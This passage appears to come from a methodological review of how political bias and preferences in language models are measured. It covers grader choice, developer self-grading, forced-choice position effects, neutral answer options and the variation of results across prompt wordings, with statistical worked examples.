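| OpenAI | A response without the five faults | GPT-5 thinking | The grader finds no fault in any response |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | A descriptive or roughly balanced text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None defined; 0 can mean balance or cancellation |

Suppose a model answers every direct question with a left-leaning opinion, but writes equally good essays for either side when a user asks for them. The Post would find that 100 percent of the answers were left-only. Anthropic's grader would rate the essays completely even-handed. Both results would be correct, because the first predicts what users get when they ask what should happen, and the second predicts whether users on the left and right get equal help with their own arguments.

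Grok shows a similar contrast, although across two versions. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness, while Grok 4.3 took a side in 73 percent of its answers to the Post. OpenAI's models gave different results in the Post's test and the Swedish study, which took place within two months of each other. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 had 30 words to answer American questions and gave mostly left-only answers. In the Swedish study, an OpenAI model dated May 2026 had room for several hundred words and wrote mostly neutral texts. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests differed in length, language, issues and type of task.

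Different definitions cannot explain every disagreement. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5's answer was that the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision on election spending should be overturned. OpenAI's criteria penalise personal opinions and one-sided coverage, so its grader should mark that answer down as well. The favourable results OpenAI published in October 2025 must therefore be partly due to the earlier models, the longer answers, the choice of questions or the grader. Running OpenAI's grader on the Post's answers would show how much the grader contributes.

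### Developers as their own graders

Anthropic checked how much its results depended on using Claude as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because most pairs pass. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90 percent, and two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed 85 percent of the time, but Anthropic does not report what share of those pairs passed.

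The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only acknowledged that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs, as well as pairs with clear differences in evidence or persuasiveness. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on Claude's stricter interpretation of the same instructions. The two graders' overall even-handedness scores still had a correlation of 0.86, so the choice of grader is unlikely to reverse the broad result.

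People may disagree with a score even when two models agree on it. Hall reports that models' grades of political bias often differ from the slant that Americans perceive in the same text. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 texts for two people to classify independently, but that check is not yet complete. Until then, the Swedish results depend on a Google model's judgement of six models, one of them also from Google.

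Self-grading adds a conflict of interest. The developer chooses the definition of bias, the questions, the settings, the grader and the date of publication, and a good result helps it commercially and politically. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its scores while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic also trains Claude for the kind of even-handedness its test measures. A high score shows that the training worked by Anthropic's definition, and a competitor that pursued a different kind of neutrality would be at a disadvantage on the test.

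None of this shows that either company manipulated its results. Anthropic ranked two competitors' models above its own and released its questions and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. OpenAI's results are harder to check because its article gives only a simplified version of the grading instructions and compares only OpenAI models. Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, because a model may miss biases it acquired in training and the public is unlikely to trust the result.

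Outside testers also have interests to disclose. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, and the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model gave the most slanted answers in the Post's test. A more useful safeguard than disclosure is to have models from several companies and people with different political views grade the same answers, and to publish each grader's scores separately.

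## What forced choice does to the numbers

A model that writes its own answer can present both sides or decline to take one. A forced choice rules this out, so a model with no preference still picks an option, and that answer is counted like any other. How much this distorts a published figure depends on what models do when they have no preference, and researchers disagree about that.

### Content and position

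Counterbalanced answers contain two pieces of information. If p₁ is the rate at which a model picks X when X comes first, and p₂ is the rate when X comes second, then

content = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

position = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

In the running example, the rates of 90 and 50 percent split into a content part of 70 percent and a position part of 20 percentage points. Adding the position part to the content part gives the first rate, and subtracting it gives the second. The counterbalanced figure of 70 percent is the content part alone.

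A content part of 0.5 means that the average favours neither outcome, but very different respondents can have that score.

| Respondent | Picks X when first | Picks X when second | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always answers B | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
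| Would answer "equal" if allowed | Unknown | Unknown | 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.50 |

The last row assumes that the model breaks ties without regard to content. It could choose at random, always give the same letter, or do something in between. A publisher could report every respondent except the first as "50 percent".

The two parts also limit each other, because both rates must be between zero and 100 percent. With a content part of 0.90, the position part can be at most 0.10. A model can be ignoring the options completely only if the content part is 0.50, so the position part matters most when the published figure is close to 50 percent.

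In the usual design, A is always the first option, so a bias towards the letter A looks the same as a bias towards first place. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) separated the two by shuffling both the order of the answers and their letters. The study collected 3,000 responses per question from each of several early models not trained as assistants, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports that the models' apparent opinions moved towards an even spread once the order was random, so position had accounted for much of the apparent difference between models. Such corrections are now standard, and the dispute is about how to interpret the even split that often results.

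### A letter that means "equal"

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model gives the same letter in both orders, it is expressing indifference in the only way the question allows. A person who doesn't care which of two gifts they receive might also just name the first. On this view, it is right to average the two orders, because a model that always answers A is then counted as choosing each outcome half the time, which a utility model represents as equal utility.

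Their clearest example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. The model consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. At $3,000, it answered A whichever order the options came in. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the options, and gave the same letter in both orders only when they were closer in value.

The researchers also fitted utilities with and without averaging the two orders. The utilities fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices much better across a wide range of models. They consider this strong evidence that the repeated letter is a learned way of signalling neutrality. The result is a good reason to average, but it does not establish their explanation, because a meaningless letter bias would also add errors to data collected in one order that averaging would reduce.

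A strong pull towards one position can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would pick X over Y 90 percent of the time if position had no influence, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a pull towards the first option multiplies those odds by 81 when X comes first and divides them by 81 when X comes second. The model then picks X almost 100 percent of the time when X comes first (odds of 729 to 1) and 10 percent of the time when X comes second (odds of 1 to 9). Averaging the two orders gives a counterbalanced figure of 55 percent, which looks like near-indifference.

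Estimating the position effect separately, as Wang and colleagues do, could in principle recover the odds of 9 to 1, but ten answers in each order are rarely enough. With X first, the model would probably pick X ten times out of ten, and that result fits odds of 50 to 1 almost as well as 5,000 to 1.

Testing more sums of money would help separate indifference from a hidden preference. A model exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should lean towards $3,100 over the car. If GPT-4o answered A in both orders for every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, its bias towards A would be hiding a wide range of preferences too weak to overcome it.

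A long list of comparisons can at least show whether a model ignores the options. If each pair is asked twenty times, a model that answers at random splits exactly ten to ten on about 18 percent of pairs, while a model that always answers A splits that way on every pair. The always-A model's average confidence would be exactly 50 percent, below the figure that Mazeika and colleagues report for random answers. GPT-4o's average confidence is far higher, which rules out random answering and always answering A as explanations for its list as a whole, though not for any single pair near 50 percent.

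### Position lock

Won and colleagues use the term "position lock" for a model that always gives the same letter, and compare it to a student who marks the first option on every exam paper without reading the question. An examiner who reverses the options on half the papers will record exactly 50 percent for each option and may mistake this for balanced judgement. Won and colleagues are criticising a general practice and do not discuss Mazeika and colleagues' study.

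In July 2026, they gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean. Eight were workplace trade-offs, such as loyalty against fairness, and ten covered other values, such as tradition against innovation. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. A dilemma counts as locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. A separate score, extremity, measures how far the counterbalanced choices are from an even split:

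extremity = average of 2 × |content − 0.5|

The score is 0 if a model splits evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always takes the same side of each. The running example would score 0.40.

| Model | Locked dilemmas, of 18 | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 |
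| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Grok 3 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The three models that look least committed have the most locked dilemmas. Won and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely arithmetic, since a locked dilemma has a content part near 0.5 and adds little to extremity. It is more informative to score locked dilemmas separately from the rest. Opus averaged 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, so its overall score of 0.34 describes neither group well.

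Some locks occur by chance. If a model has no preference and answers at random, each letter has a 41 percent chance of winning a majority of 20 answers. The same letter therefore wins in both orders 34 percent of the time, or on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's nine could be chance.

The original Claude results came from Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, which adds its own system prompt. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test through the API, which developers use to send requests directly to a model, and then with a setting that permits reasoning.

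| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Locked dilemmas | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Locked dilemmas | 18 | No result | 4 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | No result | 0.63 |

These results are hard to explain if indifference is a fixed trait of the model. DeepSeek was locked on every dilemma through one client but usually took a side when it could reason. Opus must also have become more decisive on the 11 dilemmas where it had been locked. Even if its other seven had reached the maximum score through the API, those 11 would have had to average about 0.44 (a 72 to 28 split) to produce the overall 0.66.

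A defender of averaging could reply that the models were indifferent in the first setting and formed a preference only in the second. Won and colleagues do not rule this out, because they do not claim that any setting shows a model's true values. But if the reply is correct, a published 50 percent applies only to the model with that client and reasoning setting, and readers need to know all three.

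The cause of the lock is less clear than the pattern. The paper sometimes attributes it to clients that suppress reasoning, but Opus's entire rise in extremity came from changing the client, with reasoning off before and after the change. Even when the settings allowed reasoning, Opus reasoned in only 127 of 720 answers. The later Claude Opus 5, tested in English, locked on at most one dilemma at each effort setting, including two settings at which it never reasoned.

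There is better evidence that the system prompt matters. Adding a generic prompt for AI agents to the direct API requests changed Opus's choice rates by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. But this prompt did not reproduce Opus's results from the original client, so it cannot fully explain them.

The same prompt also eliminated Opus's refusals. Without it, Opus declined to choose in 74 of 720 answers in one run and 85 in another. In some responses, Opus explained that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of 40 answers to one dilemma, but the researchers' software initially counted any A or B in the text as a choice, which made the dilemma appear locked.

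Translating the dilemmas into English also moved the choice rates of the eight models other than DeepSeek by 15 to 26 percentage points on average. Each model switched sides on two to six dilemmas. Extremity rose for most models, and for Opus it rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Won and colleagues write that Opus remained the least decided of Anthropic's models in both languages, but in their table Sonnet is slightly lower in English, at 0.81.

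Despite these problems, clear disagreements between models are more reliable than low extremity scores. A fully locked model has a content part of 0.5, so it cannot appear to take the opposite side from another model. Position lock is therefore unlikely to explain why Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the Korean dilemmas, with each model more than 10 percentage points from an even split.

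### What a neutral option changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option to the best-known forced-choice question, which produced GPT-4o's unequal exchange rates between lives. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one of the same 11 countries and saving a person from another. One version had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other left out the middle point. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders and repeated the test three times.

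On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, their scores differed. A constant bias towards one end of the scale would have cancelled out across the two orders, so the differences probably reflect the countries themselves.

When GPT-4o can answer neutrally, it declares no preference between saving one life in one country and one life in another. Khan and colleagues conclude that it values lives equally, but their result is weaker than that. A model that valued all lives equally would still prefer saving ten people in one country to saving one in another, while a model that had learned to avoid comparing nationalities might choose "No preference" there too. Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of lives, so their results cannot distinguish these two models or produce an exchange rate.

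Their other experiments show that format choices besides the neutral option also affect answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions, and either reversed the answer scale or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the average human answers across 15 countries.

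The same models also rated job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Four-, five- and six-point scales gave significantly different results on five of the six cultural dimensions, but the effects were small (0.04 to 0.09). A neutral midpoint therefore matters much more for some questions than for others.

Asking for a written explanation had larger effects on the letter ratings, up to 0.77, but these figures may be misleading because the formula multiplies each group's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. Two groups of different sizes can therefore appear to differ even when their averages are the same. This may be why one effect of 0.30 was not statistically significant.

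*Mind the Gap* tests the effect of allowing neutral answers on a larger scale, with 24 models and 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models to compare two values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, in the looser sense that includes hypothetical scenarios, they used 3,000 detailed dilemmas. In some tests the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

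When neutral answers were available, they made up 48.2 to 100 percent of each model's answers about stated preferences. On the dilemmas, Meta's Llama models mostly still picked a side, while small Mistral models almost always answered neutrally.

The researchers ranked the values without counting neutral answers, then compared each model's stated and revealed rankings. With forced choice in both the stated-preference questions and the dilemmas, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally about its stated preferences but not in the dilemmas. When models could answer neutrally in both, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

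*Mind the Gap* attributes the rise to the neutral option filtering out weak preferences, which leaves those strong enough to affect choices in the dilemmas. This is plausible, but the filter can remove most of the data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that answers neutrally on 90 percent of them leaves only 12 pairs for ranking all 16 values. A ranking based on so few decisive answers is unreliable, so the later fall does not show that the models contradict their stated values.

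The neutral option also changed the apparent effect of capability. When every question forced a choice, more capable models did not have more consistent rankings (a correlation of −0.2 across 16 models, not statistically significant). When neutral answers were allowed only for stated preferences, the correlation was 0.58. A conclusion about whether more capable models act on their stated values would therefore depend on which answers the researchers allowed.

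### The case for forcing a choice

Economists also use forced choice with people, partly because a neutral answer is easy to give and can hide a preference. If a model answers "it depends" to every question, we learn little about what it will do when it has to act. For example, software that assigns the last free hospital bed must choose one patient, even if two have equal claims.

Even a weak preference can matter when a model applies it many times. If a model picks a patient of one nationality over an equally urgent patient of another 79 percent of the time, it would favour the first nationality in about 790 of 1,000 such decisions. It might still describe the patients as equal when asked, and a test with a neutral option could miss the preference.

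GPT-4o's fitted utilities also predict its choices on held-out pairs, so the forced answers are not arbitrary. Random utility models, including the Thurstonian model, allow for indifference because two outcomes can have the same average utility.

These models cannot separately represent an inability to compare two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not decide between every pair, and call the missing comparisons preferential gaps. A question that accepts only A or B cannot record such a gap. Researchers could allow a neutral answer and keep it in the analysis, because statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties.

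Forced choice is therefore best for finding out which side a model takes when it has to take one. It is worse for measuring how much the model would give up for that side, because a slight tie-breaking habit can produce the same consistent answers as a strong preference. GPT-4o's unequal scores on the four-point scale are evidence that it leans toward some countries over others, but they do not show that it would sacrifice several lives to save one.

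### Indifference or trained caution

A neutral answer can mean that the model ranks both outcomes equally. It can also come from training to avoid certain comparisons, whatever the model would choose if forced. Training shapes all of a model's answers, so learned caution is no less genuine than indifference. In practice, the two differ in how the answers change when the question changes.

| Change to the test | Expected if the model is indifferent | Expected if it is cautious |
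|---|---|---|
| Remove the neutral option | An even split after counterbalancing | Possibly a consistent preference |
| Clearly improve one option | A choice of the better option | Continued neutral answers |
| Use a harmless subject | Neutral answers only for close pairs | Fewer neutral answers |
| Change the system prompt | Little change | Possibly far fewer neutral answers |

The existing evidence suggests that models sometimes avoid choosing out of caution. When Khan and colleagues removed the neutral option, GPT-4o's answers favoured some countries over others, although a very slight preference could have produced that result. Opus's refusals are clearer evidence of caution, because Opus did not say the options were equal when it explained them, and a system prompt stopped them.

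Other evidence is ambiguous. Won and colleagues also gave Opus eight questions of taste, such as choosing a café name or a colour pairing. Its extremity was only 0.03, compared with 0.34 on the value dilemmas through the same client. Either indifference or position lock would explain such an even split, but the researchers did not measure position lock on these questions. Caution about sensitive subjects would not explain it, since café names are not a sensitive subject.

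The label on the neutral answer also matters. "Equal Preference" expresses indifference, whereas "Depends" suggests that more information could produce a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70 percent of cases, while Qwen-3-8B's stated preferences were mostly "Depends". Combining the two answers into one neutral rate would make these models look more alike than they are.

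The most useful test for lives would be to offer GPT-4o unequal numbers of people while keeping "No preference" available. If it chose to save ten people over one regardless of nationality, its neutral answers in equal comparisons would be good evidence that it values the lives equally. If it still answered "No preference", a reluctance to compare nationalities would better explain its neutral answers.

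## Distributions across prompt variants

Researchers can counterbalance the order of two options by asking the question in both orders, but they can't test every possible wording. A model may answer "Which do you prefer?", "Which would you choose?" and "Which appeals to you more?" differently, even though they look like the same question. A publisher can therefore ask a question in many wordings and report the spread of the results instead of one figure.

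In the running example, the model picked X over Y 70 percent of the time. A report in this format might say that 70 percent is the average over 20 wordings, that the rate ranged from 42 to 93 percent, and that two of the wordings reversed the preference.

### The error of an average over wordings

An average over wordings has two sources of error. Another researcher might have chosen other wordings with other results, and a model's answers to any one wording vary because of random sampling. With k wordings and n answers to each, the standard error of the average is

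√(s_w² / k + s_n² / (kn)).

Here s_w is the standard deviation of the choice rate across wordings, and s_n is the standard deviation of individual answers to one wording. If each answer counts as 0 or 1 and the choices are near 50 percent, s_n is about 0.5. The table assumes an s_w of 0.15 and 1,000 answers per row.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Error from wordings | Error from sampling | Total error |
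|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.022 |

Asking 20 wordings instead of one cuts the error from about 0.15 to about 0.04 with no extra compute. More answers to the same wording would barely help. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, where the prompts are separate test questions rather than rewordings. Extra answers to each prompt reduce the variance within prompts but not the variance between them.

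Publishers usually calculate their intervals from the answers alone. For 1,000 answers to one wording, this gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 percentage points either side, which is correct for that wording. An interval for the model's preference across wordings should be about 30 points either side. The publisher cannot calculate this wider interval from the data, because answers to a single wording provide no information about s_w, the variation between wordings.

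Pooling answers from several wordings leads to a similar mistake. If a publisher treats 50 answers to each of 20 wordings as 1,000 independent answers, the interval is again about 3 points either side, when it should be about 7. Treating each wording's choice rate as one data point fixes this. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the 20 rates divided by the square root of 20, which includes both sources of error.

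### Ways to print the spread

The range, from the lowest choice rate to the highest, is the easiest summary to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of wordings researchers try. If the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the expected range is about 35 points for 5 wordings, 56 for 20 and 67 for 50. A study that tries more wordings will therefore tend to make the same model look less stable.

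Quantiles do not grow in this way. A publisher can give the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the rates across wordings. The outer two percentiles need many wordings, because with only 20, the 5th percentile is close to the single lowest result.

The share of wordings that reverse the preference is most relevant to a claim such as "the model prefers X". If a model picks X 70 percent of the time on average across wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would pick X less than half the time in about 9 percent of wordings. The share is misleading for close choices. A model that picks X half the time in every wording will seem to reverse its preference in about half of them by chance, so publishers should count only wordings where the rate is clearly below 50 percent.

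A full histogram shows the shape of the distribution. An average of 50 percent could come from 20 wordings that all give about 50 percent, or from ten that give 90 percent and ten that give 10 percent. In the second case, the answer depends on the wording, but neither the average nor the share of reversals would distinguish it from the first.

Random sampling also widens a histogram. With ten answers per wording, a model that had an even chance of picking X under every wording would still show a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between wordings. Readers therefore need to know the number of answers per wording, n, and researchers should subtract the sampling variance, s_n² / n, from the observed variance before they attribute the rest to wording.

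Scoring mistakes can also look like wording effects. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) notes that rule-based scoring often fails when a model's answer departs from the expected format. If a model answers one wording with a full sentence and another with a single letter, the scoring may record a change of preference even if the preference is the same. To avoid this, the study has another model score the answers, and it uses 12 prompt templates for each test.

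Some researchers reduce the distribution to one sensitivity score. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore as the expected deviation of a model's outputs from those it gives to a reference prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise compares reworded prompts with a baseline, using a flip rate and the mean absolute deviation.

Such scores depend on which wording is the baseline. Suppose nine wordings give a rate of 70 percent and a tenth gives 40 percent. The other wordings deviate from the baseline by an average of about 3 points if it is one of the nine, and by 30 points if it is the tenth.

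### High correlations in the utility study

Mazeika and colleagues offer the best-known evidence that wording matters little. They changed the forced-choice question in five ways and fitted a complete set of utilities to each version:

- They translated the question and the outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
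- They reframed the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Alpha and Beta, One and Two, or X and Y.
- They placed the question after long technical texts from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems for models to fix.

For each kind of change, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of lists of average utilities. They published the results as heatmaps and described the correlations as high throughout. The checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they provide little evidence about the study's other models.

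Mazeika and colleagues also compared the results with random utilities, which should have a correlation of about zero with a model's real ones. This standard is easy to beat, because any two versions of the question that lead a model to prefer good news to bad will produce substantially correlated utilities.

The coding texts were the most demanding change, since they surround a short question with unrelated material. Mazeika and colleagues revealed the text in ten stages and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. For GPT-4o mini, the fitted slopes ran from −0.06 to 0.07, which they call minimal drift. If those slopes are per stage, an outcome with a slope of 0.07 would gain about 0.6 units of utility by the tenth stage. With variances of 1, that gain would turn a 50–50 choice against an unchanged outcome into a 67–33 one. The shift is small compared with the range of utilities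 across the whole list, but large enough to change the answer to a close question.

### How one comparison can move while the list stays put

Easy pairs, such as $500,000 against an asteroid impact, keep the correlation over a whole list high. Suppose 500 utilities are evenly spread from −3 to 3, and a rewording shifts each one at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two lists will still have a correlation of about 0.96. But a typical pair that was evenly balanced will now split about 69 to 31, and about one in seven of the pairs that were split 70 to 30 will reverse.

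The changes could also be concentrated on a few outcomes. If a rewording raised ten of the 500 by two units each and left the others alone, the correlation would be about 0.99. But the probability of choosing one of those ten over an outcome it had previously tied with would rise from 50 to 92 percent. The high correlation would not make a newspaper headline about those ten outcomes reliable.

Correlations are also unaffected by changes of scale. If a rewording halved every utility but left the variances unchanged, the correlation would be 1, even though a 90 percent preference would fall to 74 percent. Rewording the exchange-rate question similarly kept the order of the groups but shrank the gaps between them.

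High correlations are therefore good evidence for the broad order of a list, but not for any one comparison in it, where they are weak evidence. This may also explain why GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across translations, while translation changed choice rates considerably in the position-lock study, which used difficult dilemmas. Mazeika and colleagues could resolve much of this by publishing how far the choice rate for each pair of outcomes moved between versions.

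### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines close choices. Models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. None of these choices has a right answer, and few people would expect a strong preference.

The researchers had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" in batches of ten until they had 50 wordings. For each subject, they made 200 pairs and asked about every pair in both orders with all 50 wordings, which gave 20,000 answers per model. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

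Averaged over the wordings, the models picked the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time. In 65 to 75 percent of cases, they picked the name more common among babies born in 2020. Most also favoured names that start with a vowel. The models tended to prefer soft, rounded "bouba" sounds, which the title refers to, over hard "kiki" sounds.

Blumer and colleagues then calculated the rates separately for each wording and drew a histogram for each preference. All 21 histograms they show for Gemini 2.5 Flash have a wider spread than sampling alone would produce. They conclude that a wording can activate or suppress a preference. Wordings also tended to have similar effects across subjects, so one that pulled the model towards the first option for names was likely to do so for cities.

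Other preferences held under nearly every wording. In essentially all 50 versions, Gemini favoured cities from mythology and the ancient world and disfavoured names based on medieval trades, such as Potter's Wheel. An average over wordings would not have shown which preferences were this robust.

The strength of the effect depended on the model. The variance between wordings exceeded sampling noise at the 0.05 level in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and subject in the paper's table. Both exceptions were for Gemini 3 Flash, on numbers and on names. Only nine of the 14 results were significant at the 0.001 level, although Blumer and colleagues describe nearly all the results as significant at that level.

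The table's variances between wordings correspond to standard deviations of about 3 to 10 percentage points, which gives an idea of realistic values for s_w. The earlier example used a larger value, 15 points. Even at 10 points, the interval for a single wording would extend about 20 points either side of the estimate, however many answers the researchers collected.

When asked "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always followed numerical order, and for names and cities it followed alphabetical order. These results were outliers, apparently because the model took the question as a request to sort. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also gave unusual results at times, but the researchers don't explain why, and no reason is clear from the wording.

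Blumer and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers to each wording were by finding an order of the items that contradicted as few choices as possible. For numbers, 0.2 percent of choices conflicted with the best order under the "put first" question, compared with a third under "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The "put first" question is the worse measure of preference, because the consistency comes from sorting the numbers. A publisher that chose a wording for its consistency could therefore pick the worse measure without noticing.

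For names, 7 percent of choices conflicted when taken by majority vote across all 50 wordings, compared with 10 to 28 percent for nearly every individual wording. Combining wordings can therefore reveal a more coherent order than most wordings show alone. Part of the improvement comes from having more answers per pair. These consistency tests also used an earlier data set with a different list of names.

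The study is limited as evidence about values because Blumer and colleagues chose smaller, cheaper models, and because a preference between Springdale and Summerwind may be easier to shift than one between privacy and security. But close comparisons in a value test are the most likely to shift in the same way, and a ranked list contains many of them.

### Election answers and users' identities

In the largest study in this area, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 political questions and put each to 12 models in 22 versions, nearly every day from July to November 2024. The models all date from before July 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team collected more than 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.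 The article's headline describes chatbots as "sensitive to steering".

That phrase refers to adding text to a question, not rewording it. Each question had a plain version and others that added text such as "I am a Democrat", "I am Hispanic" or "Explain your reasoning". The sensitivity analysis compares only the versions that state the user's politics or demographic group. Those statements give the model new information, and a person might reasonably adapt an answer to it.

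Cen and colleagues compared pairs of answers by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the cosine distance between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Answers to users with different stated identities were about 0.08 apart on average. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most and GPT-4's generally varied least, while GPT-4o was the most sensitive to the user's political party.

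A distance of 0.08 does not show what changed. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the American healthcare debate to a Democrat, to a Republican and to a user who identified as neither a man nor a woman. The three answers had similar content but differed in order, emphasis and some wording. A value score also needs a measure of direction, such as the share of answers that support each side.

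The study's indirect election forecasts are closer to a distribution across wordings. Many models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues asked them to predict exit polls, both for all voters and for each candidate's voters. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of Harris voters, 20 percent of Trump voters and 40 percent of all voters gave a certain answer. The overall figure is halfway between the other two, so these predictions imply an even split between the two candidates. The researchers' calculation also included Biden voters.

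The implied winner changed with the exit-poll question. A publisher who used only one question could have reported, without miscalculating, that a model predicted a Harris win or a Trump win, depending on the question. Some predictions were inconsistent with any election result. On whether life would be better for the next generation, GPT-4o predicted a smaller share of optimists among all voters than among the supporters of each of the three candidates, which is impossible if everyone voted for one of them.

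Answers to the same question also changed over time, which testing fifty wordings on one day would not detect. Models without internet access gave different responses from day to day, even at temperature 0. Several also showed lasting shifts around 3 September and 24 September that the researchers could not explain. A shift in GPT-4o on 2 October coincided with a new version of the model.

### Results for separate conditions

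Researchers can also report a few deliberately different conditions side by side. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models choose from 200 story-planning constraints under basic, quality-focused and creativity-focused instructions. Overall, the models chose constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events, and this preference was stable across the three instructions.

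Preferences about content were less stable. With the creative instruction, models chose constraints on characters 29 percent less often and constraints on setting 36 percent more often than with the basic instruction. These changes do not show inconsistency, because somebody who asks for creativity wants something different. Averaging over the three instructions would have hidden which preference was stable and which were not.

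The layout of the task sometimes had larger effects. In two versions, the models had to choose five constraints of each type, either in four separate requests or in a single one. Using a single request lowered the adjusted share of one event category by about 21 percentage points and raised that of one style category by about 15. A publisher might well regard the two layouts as equivalent and test only one.

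### Estimating the distribution at lower cost

Mazeika and colleagues' procedure needs about 179,000 answers for one model and one wording, so testing 50 wordings in full would take almost nine million. A simple alternative is to spread the same 179,000 answers over more wordings. The procedure asks about each pair twenty times, which is enough for ten wordings in both orders. If s_w is 0.15, using ten wordings instead of one would reduce the error for an evenly balanced pair from about 0.19 to 0.12.

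*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, an early method for finding the spread in results across prompt formats. It uses a set of rules, called a grammar, to generate formats an ordinary user might plausibly choose. It then searches for the formats with the best and worst results, asking more questions in those that look likely to be extreme, and reports the range between them. It needs no access to the model's internals.

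PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the whole distribution. It puts only a small share of the test questions to the model in each template, chosen so that every template and every question gets roughly equal coverage. It then fits the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i measures how well the model does with template i and β_j measures how hard question j is. If a template produces correct answers to a few hard questions, the formula predicts success on easier ones that the researchers never asked in that template. Each template's score combines the observed answers with the predicted ones, and the quantiles follow from the scores.

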